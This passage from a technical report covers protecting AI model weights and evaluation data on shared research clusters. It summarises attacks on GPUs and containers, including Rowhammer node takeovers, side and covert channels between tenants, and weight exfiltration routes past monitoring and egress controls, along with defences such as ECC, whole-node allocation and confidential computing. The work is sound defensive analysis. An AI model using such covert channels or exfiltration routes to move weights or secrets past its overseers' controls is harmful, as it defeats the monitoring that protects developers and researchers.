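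Monitoring the network is difficult too. NIST warns that a cluster's traffic can overwhelm ordinary monitoring tools, and suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic to avoid delaying the original. NCSA, a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, has a policy of monitoring all external links of one of its network zones and collecting logs centrally. Most transfers are encrypted, so monitoring usually reveals their size and destination but not their contents.

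Los Alamos National Laboratory tried this approach on one cluster for three months. Staff copied the cluster's external traffic to a separate server, where two widely used free programs scanned it for signs of attack (Wild, 2023, *Cray EX40 Cluster Network Intrusion Detection System*). The programs flagged one source for 1,610 failed logins in 14 hours, which looked like somebody guessing passwords, but all the alerts of this kind came from users' badly configured software. One node was also sending about 40,000 requests an hour for the addresses of components that didn't exist.

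The result was worthwhile because staff fixed several faults without slowing the cluster. However, it is weak evidence about detecting theft, because Wild reports no real intrusion and the project didn't test whether the programs would notice somebody copying data out. The project does show how many harmless anomalies a cluster produces, all of which somebody has to investigate.

A transfer node should be easier to monitor than a whole cluster because it does so little. Gegan (2021) argues in *Anomaly Detection for the Science DMZ*, a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Davis, that unusual behaviour stands out on a transfer node because its normal activity is predictable. Gegan measured activity such as processor and disk use on a transfer node, and used software that groups similar measurements and flags those that don't fit. In tests, the method detected a flood of false connection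 requests. Gegan also reports that it could detect an insider altering files or disguising a transfer, which network monitoring alone could miss.

Another of Gegan's tools looked for messages hidden in the delays between packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It caught nearly all the examples in its test set at close to 10 Gbit/s. This method of hiding data is generally slow, so it threatens an answer key more than a large model. All of these experiments used staged attacks, and researchers' everyday activity is less orderly. Gegan cites earlier criticism that such systems too often treat anything unusual as an attack.

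Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm a small team. If a centre handles 2,000 transfers a day and its alarm wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, staff have 20 false alarms to investigate every day. They may go years without seeing a real theft, and would soon stop checking carefully.

Alarms for unusual workloads can catch cryptocurrency mining, like that on Lengau, but not someone copying a model, which takes very little computing. Better signs of theft are an account reading a model's files without starting a job to run it, or a project sending data to a destination it has never used before. Staff can watch for these with a reasonable amount of work if only a handful of projects hold sensitive files.

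### Controlling and reviewing exports

Logs and caps are much more reliable if all data has to leave through a few fixed points. An operator can block direct internet connections from the compute nodes and send every export through designated transfer nodes, which also restricts AI agents under test. Many ordinary jobs download software or datasets while they run, so the centre has to provide local copies or a controlled route for these downloads. Guo and colleagues warn that such routes can be a security risk.

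For the most sensitive projects, a person can check each export before it leaves. Some trusted research environments already do this for medical data. The work is manageable when the exports are tables of scores or short reports, and a reviewer needs no special skill to notice a file that is far too large, such as one of 140 gigabytes. Software can do much of the checking beforehand by rejecting anything too large or in the wrong format.

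Where a cluster lets researchers query a loaded model, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends blocking all outgoing messages except replies to incoming requests. This prevents an intruder inside the system from starting a transfer, but someone outside could still extract data by sending requests. The paper therefore combines the rule with identity checks and monitoring of the replies.

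Reviewers are much less likely to notice a small amount of stolen data hidden in an ordinary-looking file, and there is little public evidence on how often they do. Review also slows research. A scientist who finds a mistake in a graph on Friday evening may have to wait until Monday for the corrected version, and will be tempted to request fewer, larger exports, which are harder to check. Reviewers also cannot stop someone from reading evaluation questions on a screen and writing them down.

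## How users are separated on a shared GPU, and where separation has failed

Controls on stored files and exports do little to protect a running model, because the job copies the weights into GPU memory, where file permissions no longer apply. If other people's programs use the same GPU, the chip and its driver (the software the operating system uses to control it) have to keep each user's data separate.

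The evaluation job described earlier needs two whole GPUs, so it would not share them with other jobs. Sharing makes more sense for small jobs. A researcher working in a notebook may use a GPU for a few seconds and then think for ten minutes, leaving a chip that cost tens of thousands of dollars idle.

### Four ways to share a GPU

In the simplest arrangement, the scheduler assigns each GPU to one job, and nobody else can use it until that job ends. But the next job will use the same memory chips, and other users' jobs may be running on the same node, under the same operating system and GPU driver.

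Time-slicing lets several programs take turns using the GPU, each for a fraction of a second. Each program has its own address space, a private numbering of memory locations that the GPU translates into physical ones. A program therefore can't normally read another program's data, but all the programs' data stays in the same memory chips between turns.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs on a GPU at once, which uses the chip more fully. Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* explains that operators can limit how much processing power and memory each program uses. Since the Volta generation (2017), each program has had a fully isolated address space. On older chips, a faulty program could overwrite another program's data without causing an error.

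Under MPS, a crash in one program can still affect the others. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that if one program stops abruptly, the others may hang, fail or produce corrupted data, and it recommends MPS only for cooperating programs that effectively form a single application. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) consider the spread of crashes a serious obstacle to using MPS on clusters with many tenants, and have designed a version that keeps the most common memory faults from affecting other programs. The Texas Advanced Computing Center's guide *NVIDIA MPS* tells researchers to start MPS inside their own jobs. This is sensible because only one person's programs then share the GPU.

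Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides some NVIDIA GPUs, mostly data-centre models, into as many as seven partitions. According to NVIDIA, each partition has its own compute units, its own part of the memory and its own path to that memory, including separate sections of the main cache. A program that crashes in one partition doesn't affect the others. The partitions still share a power supply, a driver and a connection to the rest of the node, and some information may leak between them through timing. The partitions are also too small for many language models, including the one in the evaluation job.

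| Arrangement | GPU memory | Caches | Compute units | Who a crash affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant at a time | One user's data | One user's data | One user's programs | That user |
| Time-slicing | Separate addresses, same chips | Shared | Used in turns | Usually one program, but everyone after some memory errors |
| MPS | Separate addresses, same chips | Shared | Shared at the same moment | Potentially everyone |
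| MIG | Separate addresses and separate parts of the memory | Separate sections of the main cache | Separate | One partition |

NVIDIA's descriptions of MPS and MIG mostly concern accidents, such as a crash or one program slowing down another. On two recent GPU generations, Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA goes further and describes MIG partitions as securely isolated when combined with confidential computing, a hardware protection that also keeps data from the machine's operator. MLOPart, a newer and separate feature, also divides a GPU, but NVIDIA acknowledges that it doesn't strictly isolate memory or performance.

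### Data left behind by another user

A GPU has small, fast areas of local memory beside its compute units, where programs keep intermediate results. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear this memory between programs. Anyone who could run a program on the same GPU could read what another user's program had left there, without special privileges.

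The researchers tried this on a chatbot with 7 billion weights, running on a consumer AMD card. For each answer, a second program collected about 181 megabytes of leftover data, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. The reconstruction also relied on the chatbot's weights being public, so an unpublished model would have been harder to spy on in this way. But the answers from a dangerous-capability evaluation can be sensitive even when the model is public.

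Apple has since fixed the problem in its newer processors, and Qualcomm and Imagination have issued patches. AMD added a setting that clears local memory between programs and stops them from running side by side. Administrators have to turn it on, and it may reduce the amount of work the GPU can do.

NVIDIA's GPUs weren't affected, but *LeftoverLocals* cites earlier research in which they leaked data between programs, even programs running in separate virtual machines. A fix in one generation of chips or drivers may not carry over to the next, so a centre should repeat its tests after a major update.

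### Memory corrupted by a neighbour

GPU memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. If a program reads some rows rapidly enough, charge can leak from cells in nearby rows and change the bits stored there. Researchers have known of this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory since 2014. Separate address spaces don't prevent it, because the program reads only its own data.

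*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate Rowhammer on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 graphics memory. The researchers found eight bits they could change in the parts of the memory they tested. The card's error correction was off, and the attacker and victim shared the GPU by time-slicing. The victim's software also reused freed memory immediately, which let the attacker influence where the victim's weights were stored.

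Changing one bit in each of five image-recognition models reduced their average accuracy from 71 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The effect is so large because some of the bits in a 16-bit weight form an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which overwhelms the rest of the calculation. When the researchers changed less important bits, accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

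The attacker could destroy a model's accuracy without being able to choose a particular weight. The researchers made 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour, and on average eight were enough.

This is a loss of integrity, and a checksum on the stored model wouldn't reveal it because the file on disk is unchanged. Researchers would normally notice that a model had stopped working, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation they might mistake a very low score for evidence that the model lacks the capability. Testers can guard against this by including some easy questions the model should answer correctly and by repeating part of the test on another node.

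Error-correcting memory (ECC) is the usual defence. It stores extra bits alongside the data, which let the hardware repair one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC for workstation and data-centre cards. Some Hopper and Blackwell cards also have always-on error correction inside the memory chips. AMD, the other large maker of graphics cards, also pointed customers to ECC in its response, *GPUHammer*.

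On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent and took up 6.5 per cent of the memory. These are modest drawbacks on a shared machine, especially as ECC also corrects accidental errors that could corrupt results without anyone noticing, but many owners had left it off.

### From corrupted memory to control of the node

In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported three new attacks of this kind: GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. They corrupt the GPU's page tables, which map each program's addresses to physical memory locations. A program that can alter its own page table can reach any part of the GPU's memory, including other users' data.

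In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this access on an A6000 to read a language model's weights and another program's secret encryption keys. They also altered the machine code that runs image-recognition models, which reduced accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to zero. Checking the weights in GPU memory wouldn't have detected this, because the weights were still correct.

They then took control of the whole computer. NVIDIA's driver did not properly check messages from the GPU, so a program that controlled the GPU could use false messages to gain administrator powers. The attack worked even with the IOMMU on. This hardware limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach. The other two attacks needed the IOMMU to be off, according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

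The takeover matters even on a cluster that never shares a GPU, because an attacker could use the GPU assigned to their own job to become an administrator on the node and gain access to other users' jobs and files.

Error correction (ECC) would have stopped GPUBreach, which the researchers tested only with ECC off. They found two cloud companies that rented out GPUs with ECC off by default. A university that rents extra GPUs when its own cluster is full should therefore ask the provider whether ECC is on.

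In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC was weaker than people had hoped. The paper describes a much more intense way of disturbing the memory. With ECC off, this method changed up to 23,500 times as many bits per gigabyte as GPUHammer had, and the complete takeover took about a minute on each of four workstation cards. It causes so many errors that two or three sometimes fall in the same small block, which is more than ECC can repair.

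The researchers tested the attack on their own A6000 with ECC turned on. About once an hour, it caused an error that the card could detect but not correct. Each of these errors stopped every program on the GPU and required a reset. The researchers estimate that this would make a cloud machine unavailable about 23 per cent of the time. Within 18 hours, the card had also recorded enough errors to qualify for replacement as defective.

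An attacker could also take over the computer with ECC on, but this needed much more preparation. Finding suitable memory locations took about four days, and gaining control then took less than two minutes. A job time limit, such as the 24 hours on Isambard-AI, would interrupt the preparation, and the scheduler might then assign the attacker a different card, on which they would have to start again.

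The IOMMU also limited the attacks. The researchers recorded 94 errors that the card detected, and the 26 suitable for an attack led to administrator powers only with the IOMMU off. They also found one error that ECC failed to detect and wrongly "repaired", which allowed a takeover with both protections on. Using ECC and the IOMMU together is therefore worthwhile, but it isn't a complete defence on this card.

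The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstated the result by saying that the takeover worked with ECC turned on for all four cards. The researchers rented three of the cards from a cloud company that didn't let them turn ECC on. The article also reported that no patch was available because a full fix would require new hardware, and that the researchers would publish their code on 15 November 2026. Published code greatly reduces the skill an attacker needs.

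### Workstation cards and data-centre cards

All published successes are on workstation or consumer cards. The table combines the GPUHammer, GeForge and GPUThor results, using the highest published count for each card.

| GPU | Type of card | Memory | Changed bits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | Workstation | GDDR6 | About 377,500 per gigabyte |
| RTX A6000 | Workstation | GDDR6 | About 114,500 per gigabyte |
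| RTX A4500 | Workstation | GDDR6 | About 75,000 per gigabyte |
| RTX A4000 | Workstation | GDDR6 | About 73,000 per gigabyte |
| RTX 3060 | Consumer | GDDR6 | 1,171 in total |
| RTX 3080 (laptop) | Consumer | GDDR6 | None |
| RTX 4090 | Consumer | GDDR6X | None |
| RTX Ada cards | Workstation | GDDR6 | None |
| A10, L4 and L40 | Data centre | GDDR6 | None |
| A30 and A100 | Data centre | HBM2 and HBM2e | None |

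Large AI clusters mostly use data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks the memory chips beside the processor. Isambard-AI's Hopper-generation GPUs use HBM3. Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor tested Hopper GPUs, and the negative results for the A30 and A100 are encouraging but not conclusive. In laboratory tests outside a GPU, other researchers had changed bits in HBM2 by reading a row about 20,000 times, compared with a minimum of about 12,300 for the A6000. A different pattern of reads might therefore succeed on an HBM card, although error correction inside newer memory chips would make this harder.

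Lin and colleagues add that the A100's error correction has the same basic limit as the A6000's, so it too could miss three errors in one block. This would matter only if somebody found a way to cause such errors on an A100, which Lin and colleagues haven't shown. The A100 can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it, so one user's attack would be less likely to stop everyone else's work.

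University departments often buy workstation cards because they are much cheaper, and their smaller machines may be more exposed than a national supercomputer. In August, OSG (2026), which pools computing capacity from US research institutions, warned its members about GPUThor. It noted that the pool had previously included two other models with GDDR6 memory, the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti. The A10 showed no errors in the GPUThor tests, and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed that either model is vulnerable.

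OSG advised members to start with GDDR6 cards on systems where many people can run their own programs. It also relayed NVIDIA's advice to use data-centre products where security matters most. A department that can't afford to replace its workstation cards can still use them for public models and send sensitive jobs elsewhere.

### Containers that failed to confine a job

A container can normally use only its own files and programs, so on many systems NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives it access to the node's GPU as it starts. Part of the toolkit runs with administrator privileges, and a bug in that part can let the container's owner take over the node.

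The cloud security company Wiz found two such mistakes within a year. NVIDIA released a fix for the first in September 2024, but it was incomplete, so NVIDIA released another early in 2025. The second flaw, which Wiz called NVIDIAScape, became public in July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported its severity as 9.0 out of 10, the same as the first. NVIDIAScape affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8.

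NVIDIAScape was easy to exploit. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a three-line container definition was enough to gain full control of the node. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reported that Wiz's researchers had already demonstrated the attack at a hacking competition in Berlin and won $30,000.

Both attacks required the attacker to run a container they had designed, which many research clusters let every user do. The flaws were in software on the node, so the type of GPU made no difference. A data-centre card with MIG would have been no safer, because MIG separates users inside the GPU and the attacker gained control of the node itself.

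Many clusters were less at risk because they run containers with Apptainer, a program designed for research computing. It starts containers under the user's ordinary account and doesn't normally need NVIDIA's toolkit. Kubernetes services usually need the toolkit or something similar, so a cluster that adds Kubernetes for AI work also adds this risk. Running each user's containers inside a virtual machine would add a second barrier but reduce speed somewhat.

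Updating the toolkit is much easier than updating the operating system, because staff can usually install a new version while jobs are running, and containers that start afterwards will use it. The main difficulty for a small team is hearing about the flaw in time. In *Yet another Nvidia security issue*, Nussbacher (2025) forwarded Wiz's findings to a mailing list for Israeli research computing centres the day after Wiz published them. A centre that reads such a list and can install an urgent update the same day has most of what it needs to protect itself against flaws of this kind.

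### Clearing memory and monitoring errors

Clearing GPU memory between jobs prevents the next user from reading what the last one left. A modern data-centre GPU can overwrite its entire main memory in well under a second. The cluster must also clear local memory, which is where LeftoverLocals found leftover data. If clearing fails, the scheduler should keep the GPU out of use until somebody has checked it. Clearing between jobs does not protect two users who share a GPU at the same time, unless the GPU also clears memory each time it switches between them.

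The weights may also remain elsewhere on the node. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in ordinary memory so that programs can reread them quickly, and some jobs copy a model to the node's own disk for speed. Other users can't normally open these copies, but an intruder with administrator powers could. Restarting the node after a sensitive job clears its ordinary memory, and staff can set the cluster to erase the local disk.

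Memory errors can also be a sign of an attack. A GPU counts the errors it corrects, and a healthy one should report few. A sudden rise during one user's jobs could mean a failing card or a deliberate attack, and staff would want to investigate either. OSG's notice also recommends looking for unexpected GPU resets and signs that a card has retired damaged rows of memory.

Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stopped rising, so staff need an alert before it reaches that point. The count also doesn't show how dangerous an error was. In their tests, the card recorded an ordinary correction for the error that ECC had repaired wrongly.

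Future graphics memory could deal with the cause by counting how often a program opens each row and refreshing the neighbouring rows before they lose their charge, as some newer designs for ordinary memory do. That wouldn't help a university that has just bought cards it expects to use for five or six years. NVIDIA could also make its driver check messages from the GPU, which would block GPUBreach's route to administrator powers without new hardware.

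### The cost of giving each user a whole node

Whole-node allocation is the simplest way to protect a job from other users. If no other user's job is running on the node, nobody else can corrupt the job's GPU memory, read data it leaves behind while it runs, or break out of a container on the same node. Giving each user whole GPUs on a shared node isn't enough, because someone who takes over the node through one GPU can reach the jobs on all the others.

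Allocating whole nodes can leave GPUs idle, and how many depends on the size of the job. A node on Isambard-AI has four GPUs, so a job that needs one would leave three idle, while a job that needs 400 would fill 100 nodes and leave none idle. The six-hour evaluation job would use six of the project's node-hours instead of three.

Before adopting whole-node allocation, a centre can use its scheduler's records to estimate how many GPUs the policy would leave idle. If jobs on Isambard-AI filled 80 per cent of their nodes on average, whole-node allocation for everyone would leave about 1,090 of its 5,448 GPUs idle even when the machine was fully booked. That would be hard to justify to researchers waiting in the queue, most of whom have nothing secret to protect.

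Applying the rule only to sensitive projects would tie up far fewer extra GPUs. If those projects needed 2 per cent of the machine and their jobs typically half-filled a node, they would occupy 4 per cent under the rule. The extra 2 per cent is about 109 GPUs. Researchers could reduce that number by running several parts of an evaluation side by side on one node.

Whole-node allocation doesn't protect a model's files on shared storage from an intruder with administrator privileges on a different node. If the storage system can't verify users' identities itself, it could at least accept requests for those files only from nodes running one of the project's jobs.

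## Side channels between GPU users, and what encrypted computing prevents

A user who can't read another user's data may still learn something about it by timing their own program. Programs on the same machine compete for shared hardware, such as a cache, a memory controller or the link between two GPUs. When one program uses a shared part heavily, the other waits slightly longer, and its user can measure the delay.

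In a side channel, the victim leaks information unknowingly, whereas in a covert channel two programs cooperate to pass it. One program deliberately causes delays in a pattern that represents ones and zeros, and the other measures them. A covert channel is useful to an attacker who already has a program running with access to secret data but can't send the data out by the normal routes.

In most side-channel attacks on AI, the attackers run known programs on similar hardware, record the delays that each one causes and train software to tell the recordings apart. They can identify a victim's program only if they were able to run it beforehand. The time a language model keeps the GPU busy also indicates how long its answer is, because the model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

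### Between GPUs in the same server

Giving users separate GPUs doesn't fully isolate them from each other. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) showed this on an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs and a fast connection called NVLink that lets GPUs read one another's memory. Each GPU caches recently used data from its own memory, even when another GPU requested it. A spy program on one GPU could therefore compete for cache space on the victim's GPU, using only an ordinary user's account.

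The spy distinguished six standard programs with 99.9 per cent accuracy. It could also tell whether the middle layer of a small neural network had 64, 128, 256 or 512 units, because larger layers disturbed the cache more. That is a very small detail of the model's structure. The covert channel carried 3.95 megabytes a second with 1.3 per cent errors. The researchers used a machine with no other jobs running to interfere with the signal.

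*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied the traffic on NVLink, using the same type of server and V100 GPUs on Google Cloud. Some of NVIDIA's performance counters, which help programmers see how well their software uses the hardware, reported all the traffic on a link, including other users'. A spy could use these counters to identify 18 programs with an F1 score (a measure that counts both missed and false identifications) of 97.8 per cent. A covert channel that relied only on timing reached about 71 kilobits a second (kbit/s).

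The counters even leaked information between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud, where the spy could identify the animated character another user's machine was drawing, with an F1 score above 88 per cent.

NVIDIA offers a driver update that lets administrators restrict the counters. Cloud customers often choose their own driver version, so a spy can install an older one. On a research cluster with ordinary accounts, staff choose the driver for everyone, so the restriction is much more effective there. The restriction doesn't stop attacks that rely on timing. *NVBleed* also suggests giving programs a less precise clock, though this would inconvenience researchers who need to measure performance.

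Two GPUs with no direct link between them can still leak information if they reach the computer's main memory through the same controller. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting delays in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. Their spy program read only its own data. The delay depended mainly on how many separate areas of memory the victim used, and much less on how fast the victim moved data.

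The spy used these delays to estimate the length of a language model's answers. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means that both put the answers in the same order. The team tested five models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. For models whose refusals were shorter than their answers, the spy could also tell whether the model had refused, with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy averaged over refusals and answers.

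Safety testers often want to measure refusals, so this attack could let a neighbour estimate a test's results without seeing the questions. But it works only when the victim writes to main memory continuously, as some models do when they don't fit in GPU memory. A widely used set of serving programs wrote in short bursts and leaked too little for the attack to work. Even under favourable conditions, the attack failed on about a third of the victim's fresh runs.

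Placing the two tenants on different memory controllers nearly removed the signal. Many servers have two processors, each with its own controller, so a scheduler could give one user all the GPUs attached to a processor. On Isambard-AI, each GPU is paired with its own processor and memory, which should also weaken this channel, although Song and colleagues didn't test that design. The other successful defence was to make the victim's memory use look the same whatever the victim was doing.

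### Across the partitions of one GPU

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) should separate tenants better than older ways of sharing a GPU, because each partition has its own path to memory. But Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that in the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, all the partitions shared a small cache of recent address translations, which record where each program's data sits in memory.

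On a commercial cloud, two cooperating programs in different partitions used this store to exchange data at 31 kbit/s with about 99.8 per cent accuracy. The rate stayed above 25 kbit/s while the GPU was training a neural network. In a preliminary side-channel test, a spy program always correctly identified which of six machine-learning frameworks its neighbour was using. The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA in October 2022 and had received no further news of a fix when they published.

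According to Gu, Levine and colleagues, NVIDIA says that its next generation, Hopper, closed this channel. Their paper, *Behind Bars*, reports a different one on Hopper's H100 and H200. GPUs use commands called memory barriers to keep memory operations in the right order, and a barrier in one partition slightly slowed certain reads in the others. Each new calculation started on a Hopper GPU triggers barriers. A small language model, GPT-Neo, started about 19,000 calculations while answering one prompt, so a user in another partition could measure the timing of the model's work in great detail.

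The spy used this rhythm to identify which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94 per cent. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, it found the exact number of tokens 97.4 per cent of the time. It could also estimate the length of the prompt. Together, the two lengths suggest the type of task, since a request for a summary usually has a long prompt and a short answer.

These results assume that the model handles one prompt at a time. If it handles several at once, the spy may see a set of answer lengths but can't match them to prompts. Evaluation jobs often process many questions at once to use the GPU efficiently, so they would probably leak less. Other tenants' work also interferes with the signal. Two busy neighbours reduced the covert channel's capacity from 1.57 kbit/s to between 0.77 and 0.93 kbit/s.

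The team reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025 and kept it confidential until October at the company's request. *Behind Bars* describes no fix from NVIDIA. The paper suggests combining a program's work into fewer, longer calculations, which takes a lot of engineering, or adding false barriers, which can slow the program badly.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested the GH200, the type of chip in Isambard-AI, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU reads each region of main memory, and a driver moves busy regions into the GPU's own memory. All the MIG partitions share these counters and the driver, so a spy in one partition could learn about its neighbours from how long its own data took to move.

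The spy software identified 20 language models with up to 94 per cent accuracy. When the team trained the software on one provider's machines and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72 per cent. That is still well above the 5 per cent expected from guessing, so an attacker could usefully prepare on rented hardware. The software also estimated how many tokens a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6, and recognised programs that ran only on the main processor with up to 89 per cent accuracy.

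NVIDIA told the team that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need a shared link. NVIDIA is right that the attack reveals nothing like the text of a prompt, but a tenant who chose MIG for strong isolation might reasonably expect that its neighbours couldn't tell which model it was running.

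A proper fix would give each partition its own counters and separate its use of the driver. NVIDIA's software for giving each tenant a separate driver doesn't support Arm processors, which the GH200 uses. A centre can avoid the tested form of the attack by not dividing its GPUs. The researchers add that tenants with different GPUs in one node may still delay each other through the shared driver, which would matter for an evaluation job that occupied half a node on Isambard-AI.

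*Veiled Pathways* describes channels that use changes in the GPU's clock speed to carry information between MIG partitions. Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked cloud GPUs shared by virtual machines. They identified web pages that another user was viewing and revealed hidden opponents in a video game.

### What the spies learned, compared with a stolen login

None of these experiments recovered a model's weights. The table shows the most detailed information each one obtained about AI work and its highest covert-channel data rate. The last column shows how long it would take to send the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier example at that rate, ignoring errors.

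| Experiment | Boundary | Information about AI work | Covert rate | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Separate GPUs with NVLink | Size of one layer, from four options | 3.95 megabytes/s | 10 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues, *NVBleed* | Separate GPUs with NVLink | Which known program was running | 71 kbit/s | 6 months |
| Zhang and colleagues, *TunneLs for Bootlegging* | MIG partitions, Ampere | Which of six frameworks | 31 kbit/s | 14 months |
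| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | MIG partitions, GH200 | Which of 20 models; number of tokens | 15.5 kbit/s | 2.3 years |
| Gu and colleagues, *Behind Bars* | MIG partitions, Hopper | Which of 20 models; length of answers | 1.57 kbit/s | 23 years |
| Song and colleagues | Separate GPUs, shared main memory | Length of answers; refusals | 20 bits/s | 1,800 years |

All of these attacks need only ordinary user privileges, except that the cloud attack in *NVBleed* also required an older driver. But the attacker's program must run on the same server as the victim's, and often on the same GPU. Cluster users can't normally choose their server, so an attacker might have to submit many jobs before one ran on the same server as the target project.

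A thief with a project member's login can copy the whole model in about 19 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s connection, without specialist GPU knowledge. A successful side-channel spy might learn the model's name, which is rarely a secret if the model is public. An unpublished model is harder to identify because the spy can't have recorded it in advance. A centre with limited staff should put protecting logins and file permissions well ahead of side-channel attacks.

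The DGX-1 covert channel could in theory carry the whole model in ten hours. However, the sending program would already need permission to read the weights, and it could usually send them over the network much faster. The covert channel would also only carry the data to another user's job on the same server, so the thief would still have to get it out of the cluster.

Covert channels are a more realistic threat to small secrets in an enclave with strict limits on egress. Malicious software inside the enclave could pass a secret to an accomplice's job outside it if the two shared a node. At 20 bits a second, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 13 seconds, and sending the answers to 1,000 four-option questions would take 100 seconds. Giving sensitive projects whole nodes removes every channel in the table.

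People with access to the hardware have learned much more. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments from 2020 and 2021 that reconstructed deep-learning models by monitoring the traffic between a computer's components. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted weights from protected hardware by studying encrypted data. Such an attack normally requires the machine operator's privileges, which ordinary cluster users don't have.

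### How confidential computing protects a running model

Confidential computing defends against the machine's operator and anyone who has taken over the operator's account. It protects the weights while a job is using them, which encryption at rest does not do.

NVIDIA introduced it for GPUs with the Hopper generation. NVIDIA publishes only part of the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out much of the rest by observing how the software and an H100 communicate. A protected job goes through five stages:

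1. The job starts in a confidential virtual machine. The main processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the node's own operating system never have. An administrator can stop the virtual machine but can't read its memory.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It checks NVIDIA's signature on its internal software, sets up a protected area of memory and restricts what the rest of the computer can control.
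3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys. They use these keys to protect the commands and data that pass between them, including the weights.
4. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software is running. The GPU's signing key derives from a unique key that NVIDIA puts into the chip during manufacture.
5. The model's owner checks both statements. If they match an approved set-up, the owner's server sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts the weights.

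The GPU can't do this without protection in the main processor, such as Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. Anyone who broke into the confidential virtual machine could also access the data on the GPU.

The protection also varies between GPU generations. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its NVLink traffic. Its memory chips are in the same package as the processor, so they are very hard to tap. The unencrypted links are a bigger problem for models that need several GPUs, because secure traffic between H100s must pass through the host computer. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts both memory and links.

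A developer that lends weights to a university can keep the decryption key on its own server and release it only to software it has approved, so it doesn't have to trust the university's account of what is running. It can also end the loan by refusing to release the key again, although it should require the software to erase the decrypted weights when each job finishes.

How well this protects against a stolen login depends on the approved software. If the software only loads the model and answers questions, a thief with a researcher's login can question the model but can't copy it. If it also provides a command line, the thief can use that to read the weights. Many evaluations need only questions and answers, but limiting the software to those would hinder researchers who need to alter a model or examine its internal activity.

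### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows language models by between about 1 and nearly 40 per cent, depending mostly on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs on the same server with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell confidential computing and would benefit from a low figure, but they also publish the unfavourable results.

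| Work on Blackwell B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering questions on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Answering questions on one GPU, adapted software | Typically about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Answering questions on eight GPUs, adapted software and long answers | About 3–4% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPU itself calculates at almost full speed, and most of the slowdown on one GPU comes from communication with the main processor. Each instruction to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses a protected channel. One common serving program sent about 185 instructions for each step of an answer, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Bundling many instructions into one removes most of this delay. Adapted software can also let the GPU keep calculating while it sends back each token. The standard software in the table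 couldn't do this in confidential mode.

With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds another delay. The delay matters most while the model processes the question, so short answers lose a larger share of their speed. On eight GPUs, the loss was about 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens and about 1 per cent for answers of 2,048. A multiple-choice test would therefore probably slow down more than a long hacking task. Training requires GPUs to communicate frequently, and *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) also identifies this communication as an important source of delay.

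Loading a model takes much longer too. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, copying 140 gigabytes from main memory to a GPU would take 40 seconds instead of 3. The delay hardly matters for a six-hour job, but would irritate someone who kept restarting a short one.

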